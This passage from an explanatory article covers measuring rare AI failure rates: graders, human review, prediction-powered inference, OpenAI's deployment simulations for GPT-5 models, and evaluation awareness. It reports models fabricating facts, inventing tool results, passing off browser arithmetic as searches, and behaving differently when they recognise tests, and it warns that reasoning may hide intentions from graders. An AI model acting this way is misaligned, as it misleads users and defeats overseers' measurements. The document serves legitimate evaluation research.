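The cheapest remedy is to have a stronger grader check the replies the first one flags. The stronger grader might be a larger model that reads the whole conversation. It would be expensive to run on every reply, but in the example it has to check only 58 of every 100,000.

Suppose the second check has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the 58 flagged replies. On average, it keeps 7.6 of the 8 real failures and 2.5 of the 50 false alarms, so about 75% of the remaining flags are real. The total of about 10 flags matches the true number of failures only by coincidence, because the 2.5 false alarms roughly offset the 2.4 missed failures.

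The evaluator has to measure the second grader's specificity on replies that the first grader flagged. These are hard cases, such as replies to a novelist's questions about poison, and two language models may misread them in the same way. If the second grader kept half of the false alarms instead of a twentieth, only 23% of the final flags would be real. A second opinion can also leave cases open. In one round of Zhang and colleagues' reviews, a second reviewer tried to refute each of 147 suspected problems. It confirmed 85, refuted 22 and left 40 unresolved.

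A second stage can't catch failures that the first one missed, so the first-stage grader should flag borderline cases too. The extra false alarms only add some work for the second stage.

### Human review of flags and a sample of the rest

Human reviewers can replace the second grader. In a sample of one million replies, the grader in the example flags 580, of which 80 are real failures. At three minutes each, people could review all 580 in 29 hours. The evaluator would then know how many real failures the grader caught without estimating its specificity.

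The other 20 failures are among the 999,420 unflagged replies. To estimate how many there are, reviewers label a random sample of these replies, and the evaluator weights each sampled reply by the inverse of its probability of selection. If reviewers read 10,000 of them, each reply had about a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so each failure they find counts as about 100.

This estimate is correct on average, but each failure found in the sample raises it by 10 per 100,000. The 10,000 replies have an 82% chance of containing no failures, which gives an estimate of 8 per 100,000, and a 16% chance of containing one, which gives 18. Even if the sample contains none, the upper limit on missed failures by the rule of three is 30 per 100,000, three times the true rate of all failures. Reviewing the sample would take 500 hours, compared with 29 for the flagged replies.

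Most graders can give a score as well as a yes or no, and evaluators can use the scores to choose more efficiently which replies to review. Suppose that 15 of the 20 missed failures are among the 10,000 unflagged replies with the highest scores. Reviewers could then read 2,000 of those, weighting each by 5, and 8,000 of the rest, weighting each by about 124. For the same number of labels, this stratified sample reduces the standard error from 4.6 to 2.8 per 100,000. The improvement depends on the scores being informative, and a failure with a very low score still has less than a 1 in 100 chance of being reviewed.

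People miss failures too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, and 8 conversations were on both lists. On review, 7 of the 8 disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. Human review of flagged and unflagged replies therefore estimates the rate of failures that reviewers recognise, which may be lower than the true rate.

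### Planted failures

Measuring a grader's sensitivity from a random sample is slow, because 10,000 replies contain only about one failure. Evaluators can instead plant known failures among the replies and count how many the grader flags. These failures might come from earlier models or red-team exercises, or evaluators might write them themselves.

If the grader catches 80 of 100 planted failures, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 71% to 87%, which is accurate enough to be useful. Dividing the 80 real failures that reviewers confirmed among the flags by the sensitivity of 80% gives 100 failures per million, or 10 per 100,000. Uncertainty about sensitivity alone gives a range of 9.2 to 11.3 per 100,000. People need to read only 580 flags and check that the planted failures are genuine.

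Planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones. If the grader caught 80% of the planted failures but only 40% of the natural ones, an estimate corrected using the 80% figure would be half the true rate, and the planted set would not reveal the error. Fiedler's results suggest being especially careful with failures taken from an older model. A planted set also contains only the kinds of failure that someone has already thought of.

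### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a grader's labels for the whole sample with human labels for a random part of it. The evaluator finds how far the grader's rate differs from the human rate in the part with both labels, then subtracts that difference from the grader's rate in the whole sample:

estimate = flag rate in the whole sample − (flag rate in the labelled part − human rate in the labelled part)

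In the example, the flag rate is 58 per 100,000 and the expected difference is 48, which leaves 10. The method is correct on average without any estimate of sensitivity or specificity. A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its labels are less informative:

estimate = human rate in the labelled part + λ × (flag rate in the whole sample − flag rate in the labelled part)

The evaluator chooses λ to minimize the variance. In the example, the best value is about 0.14, so the result depends mostly on the human labels.

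In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' replies. They used 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges agreed only loosely with the voters, with sensitivities of 64% to 82% and specificities of 44% to 74%. With human labels for 10% of the votes, PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, and about 90% of them contained the true win rate. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, intervals from the raw judgments never contained the true rate.

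The true win rates in that test were all close to 50%. For rare failures, how evaluators choose the replies for human labelling matters more than the formula. The table applies the methods to the running example, with one million replies and a true rate of 10 per 100,000. The figures come from the standard variance formulas.

| Method | Replies for human labelling | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
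| Rogan-Gladen, sensitivity known | 10,580 at random | 27 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10,580 at random | 22 |
| Human labels alone | 10,580 at random | 9.7 |
| PPI++ | 10,580 at random | 9.2 |
| All flags and a random sample of the rest | 580 flags, 10,000 others | 4.6 |
| All flags and a stratified sample of the rest | 580 flags, 10,000 others | 2.8 |
| All flags, divided by sensitivity on 100 planted failures | 580 flags | 1.2 |

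With labels spread at random, the first two methods are worse than ignoring the grader, and PPI++ is only slightly better. A random sample of 10,580 replies contains about six flags and one failure, too few to show how the grader errs. The grader is most useful for deciding which replies people should read. Chen and colleagues sketch, but don't test, a version of their estimator in which the chance that a person labels a reply depends on the grader's output. In the example, this gives the same result as reviewing every flagged reply and weighting a sample of the rest. The last method in the table has the smallest standard error because it assumes that the grader catches natural failures as often as planted ones. That standard error doesn't include the risk that the assumption is wrong.

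Evaluators shouldn't use planted failures to calibrate prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues showed that this method becomes biased when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the test set. They also showed that the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays correct in that case, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both sets. The bias can be large when failures are rare. If half of the labelled set were planted failures, the untuned prediction-powered formula would put the example's failure rate at about 10% instead of 0.01%.

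### Grading without the reasoning trace

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. Developers can give this reasoning trace to a grader, but outside evaluators usually can't see it. Some failures are visible without it. A grader can recognise a graphic description of violence from the reply alone, and can often detect calculator hacking from the tool calls.

Other categories depend on what the model was trying to do or had reason to believe. Williams and colleagues call a statement a "fabricated fact" when a model presents it as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. Suppose a model tells a user that a museum opens at nine. The reply is an honest mistake if the model's reasoning shows that it misread the museum's website, but a fabrication if the reasoning shows that it found no opening hours and decided to make some up. The reply reads the same either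 way, so a grader can't tell which it is without seeing the reasoning.

OpenAI's researchers measured the effect of withholding traces using public WildChat conversations. They graded the new models' replies with and without the trace, and compared the resulting rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. For the misalignment categories, Williams and colleagues found a mean multiplicative error of 2.5x with traces and 3.1x without them across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Sheahan and Carroll, who covered five models, report 3.6x with traces and 4.0x without. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, the worst affected category, in which a model presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete.

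These results suggest that outside evaluators can still get rough rates for many kinds of misbehavior without traces, but they are weak evidence that traces don't matter. The test covered only a few models and categories, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The conversations were also two to three years old, and their age caused other errors that may have masked the effect of removing the trace. Finally, the test compared overall rates rather than individual labels, so a grader without the trace could miss five fabrications, wrongly flag five honest mistakes, and still get the right total.

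Access to the trace helps only if the trace reflects why the model acted as it did. Williams and colleagues think this generally holds today, but warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out key steps or learn to hide their intentions. The grader's sensitivity would then fall without any obvious sign. If it fell from 80% to 40% in the running example, reviewers would confirm 4 failures per 100,000 instead of 8, and the new model would appear twice as safe as the old one. Testing the grader on planted failures from older models wouldn't reveal the drop, because those models reason more clearly and the grader would still catch 80% of their failures. Reading more unflagged replies wouldn't correct the estimate either, because the reviewers would rely on the same uninformative traces.

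## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Before a release, an evaluator can grade a new model's replies but has no conversations between it and real users. If the developer already has a product, deployment simulation can reuse people's conversations with the previous model. The evaluator cuts each conversation off at a user message, has the new model write the next reply, and uses the share of unsafe replies as a forecast of the failure rate after release. Williams and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

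### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from the previous model's recent traffic. Keep each message and everything before it, which together form the prefix, and discard everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write one reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
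4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each behavior, and record the flag rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked the old model for hotels in Lisbon, received a list, and then asked which was cheapest in May. The prefix contains the first request, the old model's list and the question about May. The candidate model answers only that question. If it claims to have looked up prices when it hasn't, the grader flags the reply. The old model's answer about May isn't used.

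Every user message is equally likely to be selected, so a long conversation is more likely than a short one to contribute a prefix, and the result is a rate per reply.

### The GPT-5 study

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

| Model | Dates of the traffic | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
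| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to 26, 2026 | 700,000 |

The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after software had removed identifying details. They left out temporary chats and any conversations from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, or the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process. The resulting rates describe consumer chat without attachments, and could be quite wrong for a law firm that uses the same model to summarise contracts.

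The study tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine included inventing tool results, claiming to be working in the background, and mentioning in the reasoning that the conversation was an evaluation. GPT-5 graders labelled only the final reply in each trajectory.

GPT-5 had no predecessor in the study, so the researchers had forecasts for three releases, or 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

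### Two scores for a forecast

Multiplicative error is the forecast divided by the outcome or the outcome divided by the forecast, whichever is larger. If the real rate is 30 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 45 both have an error of 1.5x. Williams and colleagues use this score for most of their results because they care mainly about errors that would change the expected number of incidents severalfold.

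For their statistical tests they used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast rate p and K failures among N replies, it is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better. With 30 failures in 100,000 replies, a perfect forecast of 30 per 100,000 scores 273.3, the forecast of 20 scores 275.5, and the forecast of 45 scores 276.2.

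The two scores can rank methods differently. Multiplicative error weights every behavior equally, while the log-likelihood penalty for a given multiplicative error grows with the number of failures. The penalty for the same 1.5-fold error is ten times as large with 300 failures as with 30, so common behaviors dominate an average across categories. The log-likelihood also penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor, although underestimates are more dangerous for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

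### Accuracy

Across the 60 pairs, forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as 1.5x and the worst errors as roughly ten times larger.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every release, and any method that reproduces this ordering will have a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviors, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates.

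That assumption, the previous-rate baseline, takes no extra work, so a simulation is worth running only if its estimates are more accurate. The table compares the two for eight of the 20 behaviors, in flagged replies per 100,000. The first two columns include the small correction for low counts described earlier.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Closer |
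|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Forecast |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Forecast |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Forecast |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Old rate |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
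| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

Across all 20 behaviors, both methods had a median error of about 1.5x. The simulation was within a factor of two for 15 behaviors, and the old rate was for 13. But the simulation's worst error was 21x, compared with about 5x for the old rate.

The log-likelihood gave a similar result. The simulation scored better than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but slightly worse on average. To test the difference, the researchers reversed the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination, just over a million, and counted how often the resulting average favored the simulation at least as much as the real one did. This happened in about 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that simulation is more accurate overall than assuming no change.

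Three behaviors largely determined that average. Per 100,000 replies, the simulation's penalty was higher than the baseline's by 99.6 for fabricated facts and by 57.0 for calculator hacking, and lower by 97.4 for misstated tool results. The other 17 differences add up to only 5.4. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favored the simulation. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives for fabricated facts, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the grader for that category as less precise than the others.

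The simulation did much better against the baseline when rates changed a lot. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rates of 11 behaviors changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and the simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the baseline for eight of them. It had a smaller error for only three of the nine behaviors that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this difference to a bias in their simulation that matters most when real rates change little. OpenAI argues that large changes are the ones a developer most needs to foresee.

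However, those 11 behaviors are the ones for which the old rate was wrong by at least 1.5x, so the comparison excludes every case in which the old rate was a good guess. An evaluator can't make this selection before release, because it depends on the outcome, but can see how far the forecast differs from the old rate. In the published figures, the two differed by a factor of 1.5 or more for eight behaviors, and the forecast was closer to the actual rate for four of them. A forecast of a large change was therefore worth investigating, but in this release it was no more reliable than the old rate.

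The direction of change was easier to predict. Among behaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5x, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84% of the time. For nine kinds of disallowed content over the three releases, it was right about 12 of the 13 large changes and 8 of the 14 small ones. (A later section compares these predictions with those from adversarially selected prompts.)

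Errors in past forecasts also give a more realistic range for a new forecast than the sampling interval does. Suppose a simulation finds 40 failures in 200,000 replies, a rate of 20 per 100,000 with a Clopper-Pearson interval of 14 to 27. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, so even a range of 10 to 40, a factor of two either way, would have missed the outcome about a quarter of the time.

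### Preregistration and its corrections

A forecast is a fair test only if the forecaster can't adjust it to fit the outcome. Williams and colleagues therefore registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts, scoring rules and hypotheses on a public research registry in early March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The outcomes came from the period from 7 to 21 days after release, and nobody on the team looked at them until April 21.

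The team found two mistakes. One was in the comparison with adversarially selected prompts. The other was a transcription error in the previous-rate baseline, where someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The next table shows how the comparison with the old rates changed. The penalty difference is an average over behaviors, per 100,000 replies. A negative number means the simulation did better.

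| Forecasts | Behaviors on which simulation scored better | Penalty difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March, before release | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| April 20, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 |
| April 20 forecasts, data corrected | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |

The transcription error made the old rate look like a poor guess. Correcting it changes the difference for fabricated facts from about −121 to +100, which alone moves the average over 20 behaviors from −7.8 to +3.2. That one correction reverses which estimate appears better, although neither result is statistically significant.

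OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered in its announcement of the method. The team did fix them before seeing the outcomes, which prevents deliberate or accidental tuning. But the team made the forecasts in the main results several weeks after the release, so they don't show what OpenAI would have known when it decided to release the model. Only the March forecasts existed by then, and they did slightly worse on average than the old rates.

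### The largest miss

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in the browser and presents it as a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose to 35.2.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and only three or four at the forecast rate. Either people used GPT-5.4 in contexts that were rare in GPT-5.2's traffic, or the model behaved differently in the simulation than in the product.

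To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own traffic, which was possible only after release. This second simulation has the same mix of contexts as the real product, so a gap between its rate and the real one, beyond sampling noise, comes from the simulated conditions. Williams and colleagues call it environment fidelity error. The gap between the two simulations comes from the prefixes, since everything else is the same, and they call it prefix fidelity error. The factors multiply:

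real rate/forecast = (real rate/second simulation) × (second simulation/forecast)

The first factor on the right is the environment error and the second is the prefix error. Because they multiply, they can cancel. If the environment halved a rate and the old prefixes doubled it, the forecast would be right, but only by luck.

GPT-5.4 produced 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 in the real product, about 21 times the simulation's rate of 1.7. Williams and colleagues report that with a perfect environment, the largest error for any behavior would have been about 2.5x. The prefixes can therefore account for at most a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Even with prefixes from GPT-5.4's own users, the simulation would have produced at most about 4 cases per 100,000.

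The team suspects that such errors arose mainly because they had generated the simulated replies with different software from the kind that runs ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking would be especially sensitive to this difference because it consists of a tool call. If the simulated browser returned errors or was unavailable, a model that would normally misuse it might do the sum some other way.

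The prefix error was small, probably because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products with many of the same users. OpenAI sees this as good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how people will change their habits. That view is reasonable for an update of this kind, but prefix error might not stay small for a model that people used in new ways.

### Comparing one simulation with another

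An evaluator who can't remove the environment error can try to cancel it by simulating the old model as well. In the harassment example, the forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 was well below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0, which looked like a large improvement. But a simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6, so the simulated rate fell by only 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 54, which is much closer to the outcome of 63.4.

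The same adjustment reduces the median error from about 1.5x to 1.2x for the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures for both simulations. It didn't help with every behavior, and it assumes the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor. If GPT-5.4 used tools more than GPT-5.2 did, a faulty browser would distort GPT-5.4's rates more, and the comparison would still be biased.

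OpenAI adopted this approach in July 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time. Its researchers ran both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's traffic and reported the differences. Disallowed sexual content rose from about 50 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.5 to about 70 with GPT-5.6 Sol, while unsafe responses on mental health fell from about 30 to 20. The researchers called a change significant if noise had less than a 10% chance of producing it, and they did not correct for testing many behaviors at once. With that threshold, up to one in ten behaviors that hadn't changed would appear to have changed.

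They also measured the environment error directly by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own traffic. The median error was 1.2x for disallowed content, mostly consistent with noise, and 1.5x for misaligned behavior, where several errors were too large to be noise. These figures suggest that the simulation was better than the one that missed calculator hacking, but they exclude the prefix error, so they don't test the forecasts.

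That test is harder to carry out than the five-step procedure implies, because the measuring tools keep changing. In April, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and forecast about 56 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. In July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of that sixfold gap must come from changes in the traffic, the simulation or the graders. OpenAI acknowledged that it had changed the simulation too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against real traffic. To keep a forecast testable, an evaluator has to preserve the software and graders that produced it.

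OpenAI again reported a relative result for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Choosing the sampling window

Failure rates can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues calculated weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and compared the variation within each release with the change from one release to the next. For the median behavior, rates varied more within a release than between releases, but the reverse was true for the quarter of behaviors that varied most.

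OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during the period, which may explain part of the weekly variation. Some of it is probably sampling noise. The GPT-5.1 sample had about 50,000 conversations a week, so a behavior with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear two or three times a week on average. By chance, it could appear once in one week and four times in the next, which would look like a fourfold rise.

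If the real variation is large, the choice of weeks can matter as much as the choice of model. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used prefixes from December 11 to January 31, which includes the winter holidays, while the outcomes came from mid-March. The researchers chose a long window to cover more kinds of conversation and average out seasonal effects. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

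Relying only on recent traffic also has risks. Two weeks dominated by an election or by university exams would overrepresent certain requests, and a short window may contain too few conversations to measure rare failures. An evaluator with a long record could make the main forecast from the last few weeks and then repeat it on earlier weeks. If the same candidate model had a harassment rate of 30 per 100,000 on January's prefixes and 60 on February's, a single forecast of 60 would overstate its precision.

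The variation also affects the check after release. The GPT-5.4 outcome was measured over two particular weeks, and the same forecast might have had a different error in another two weeks.

### One reply per conversation

The simulation replaces only one reply. The earlier replies in the prefix still come from the old model, and no user responds to the new reply. In real use, a new model's first answer influences the user's next message, and a small tendency can build up over many exchanges. If a new model were slightly more flattering than the old one, some users might confide in it more, and its later replies might encourage their dependence. A simulation that always started from the old model's less flattering replies would miss that.

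Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Their prefix error also provides indirect evidence, because the prefixes from GPT-5.4's own traffic contain its earlier replies and users' reactions to them. Switching to those prefixes changed no rate by more than about 2.5x, so users' adaptation to the model during the first three weeks can't have had a very large effect on the 20 behaviors, unless another difference in the traffic offset it. Slower changes in how people use a model wouldn't appear in such a short period. The real rate of encouraging emotional reliance was three times the forecast, as one would expect if the missing interaction mattered, but a fault in the environment could also explain it.

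### New abilities and unknown failures

Old conversations contain only the requests people made of the old model. If a new model can book travel or manage a bank account, few users will have asked its predecessor to do so, and the simulation will give the new model few chances to make mistakes such as booking the wrong flight. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method still works after a large change in a model's abilities or tools. They also found that traffic might change for other reasons, including world events and changes to privacy rules that alter which conversations a developer may reuse.

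Even for familiar uses, OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, because the sample is too small.

Only one case provides evidence that the method can discover unknown failures. The only significant new misbehavior that the researchers know of in this ChatGPT traffic was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. They report that their automated search of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release. But they ran that test after the behavior was already known, and the behavior was relatively common. A search of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new, so the researchers could not use that release to test whether simulation would have revealed a new failure in advance.

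The forecast for GPT-5.4 suggests that the search could easily have missed calculator hacking if it had first appeared in that model. A simulation with 200,000 prefixes would have contained three or four examples, fewer than the ten that the researchers assumed their search would need. Yet the behavior went on to occur hundreds of times in every million real replies.

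## Making test conditions match real use

The forecast of calculator hacking failed mainly because the simulated product differed from the real one. A larger sample or a better grader can't correct that kind of error. They also can't correct the error that arises when a model recognises that it is in a test, or when the test prompts come from a different mix of people and tasks than in real use. Evaluators can check for each of these problems, but passing the checks doesn't guarantee that the estimated failure rate is accurate.

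### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a full trajectory and asked whether it came from real traffic or from a test. They also used one monitor to search the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another to search for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about the oversight of its work.

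They applied these measures to real ChatGPT conversations, to simulated ones and to several traditional tests. The alignment tests give a model opportunities to scheme against its developers or to cheat at coding tasks. The capability tests include AIME, a mathematics competition, and SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs.

| Measure | Real traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
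| Separate copy labels the trajectory a test | 5.38% | 98.9% or more | 98.9% or more |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% | None found |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 62% to 76% | 0.84% or more |

In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

The separate copy relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Ordinary use therefore includes some prompts that look like tests. Removing them all would make an evaluator's sample less natural.

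In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own traffic. In a real forecast, the new model would continue conversations containing the old model's replies, which might be unlike its own. In the GPT-5.4 study, graders found reasoning that mentioned a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 simulated replies, which used GPT-5.2's prefixes, and in 2.2 of every 100,000 real ones. The old prefixes didn't noticeably increase the rate, but the simulated figure represents only about five cases.

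A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unspoken recognition in six open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.7 for every model. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 94% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the reply mentioned a test. A model that rarely mentions being tested may therefore still recognise tests, so its silence is weak evidence that it hasn't.

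The probe may have been responding partly to format, as many apparent test detectors do. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model scored 0.714 on the same scale, compared with 0.819 for people. When the researchers varied format and purpose independently, so that some genuine requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance, because it had been recognising the layout of a benchmark rather than the purpose of the conversation.

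### Whether recognition changes behavior

Recognition biases an estimate only if the model behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model fails in 20 of every 100,000 replies when it takes a conversation to be real, and in 5 when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 5.38% of real conversations, its natural failure rate is

0.9462 × 20 + 0.0538 × 5 = 19.2 per 100,000

A simulation in which the model suspected a test 2.6 times as often would give 17.9, only 7% below the true rate. A traditional test that the model always recognized as a test would give 5, about a quarter of the true rate. If suspicion had no effect on behavior, every setting would give 20.

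Measuring how test awareness affects a model's behaviour is harder than measuring whether the model recognises tests. One approach is to suppress the internal activity associated with awareness and see whether the model misbehaves more. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. We would expect this if the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, but the same features might also make it refuse harmful requests whether or not it suspects a test.

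In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They identified neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model's reasoning mentioned a test, then held 5,000 of them at the average level they had in the rest of the reasoning. Across four models and several sets of harmful requests, the reasoning mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of replies before the intervention and in at most 1.4% after it.

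When Feng and colleagues suppressed the neurons in QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, refusals also fell, even among replies whose reasoning didn't mention a test. The drop in mentions of tests explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. Many of the neurons also pushed the model towards refusal. When the researchers suppressed the neurons but preserved this effect, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of tests stayed rare. An evaluator who attributed the whole fall in refusals to reduced awareness would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of awareness. The half that didn't come back could reflect unspoken awareness or some other function of the neurons.

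Researchers can also change how the prompt describes the situation. Nayan and colleagues put harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The first drop suggests that models behave better when they know someone is testing them, but perhaps either statement makes the consequences of the reply more prominent.

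Most individual models didn't respond strongly to framing. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing produced a significant change, and a cruder keyword-based grader found just one. Only one of the 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be more affected by changes in framing.

A fall in refusals doesn't always mean more harmful answers. In a separate experiment on a small DeepSeek model, describing a task as hypothetical reduced outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. An increase in ambiguous replies accounted for most of the drop in refusals.

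The effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. This is a correlation, and the requests that prompted the two interpretations may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that suspecting a test could raise a model's failure rate as well as lower it.

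These experiments don't give evaluators a reliable way to correct a test result for the model's awareness that it is being tested. They also focus on harmful requests and alignment tests, so they provide little evidence about failures such as inventing a tool result in an ordinary chat. Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by using contexts in which the model suspects a test about as often as it does in real use, because they then don't need to know how much that suspicion changes its behavior.

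### Simulating an agent's tools

An evaluator can replay a chat with little more than its text. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services, and many of those calls change what later ones return. By the time an evaluator replays the task, people may have edited the code, a broken server may be working again and some web pages may have disappeared. Rebuilding all of this exactly is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems instead is unsafe, because it could leak private data or make damaging changes, which are among the harms the evaluator wants to forecast.

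Williams and colleagues instead used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools. When the candidate model called a tool, GPT-5.4 wrote the result that the real tool would probably have returned. They gave the simulator four aids:

- The original trajectory. If the candidate repeats one of the old model's calls, the simulator can return the recorded result, and for a similar call it can write a plausible variation. This also reproduces the original failures, such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior. The record becomes less useful when the new model takes a very different route.
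- The code as it stood at the time. The simulator has a copy in a container, an isolated computing environment, where it can run commands that don't need the network and return their actual output.
- A database of past tool calls and results from other conversations. The simulator can search it to see what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services. The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

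Suppose an agent runs a project's tests, reads a bug report and marks the bug as fixed. The simulator can run the tests in the container and read the report from the live service, but it can't change the report, so it has to make up a confirmation. If the agent then checks its work, the live service will still list the bug as open, so the simulator must keep a record of the change and return a report that shows the bug as fixed.

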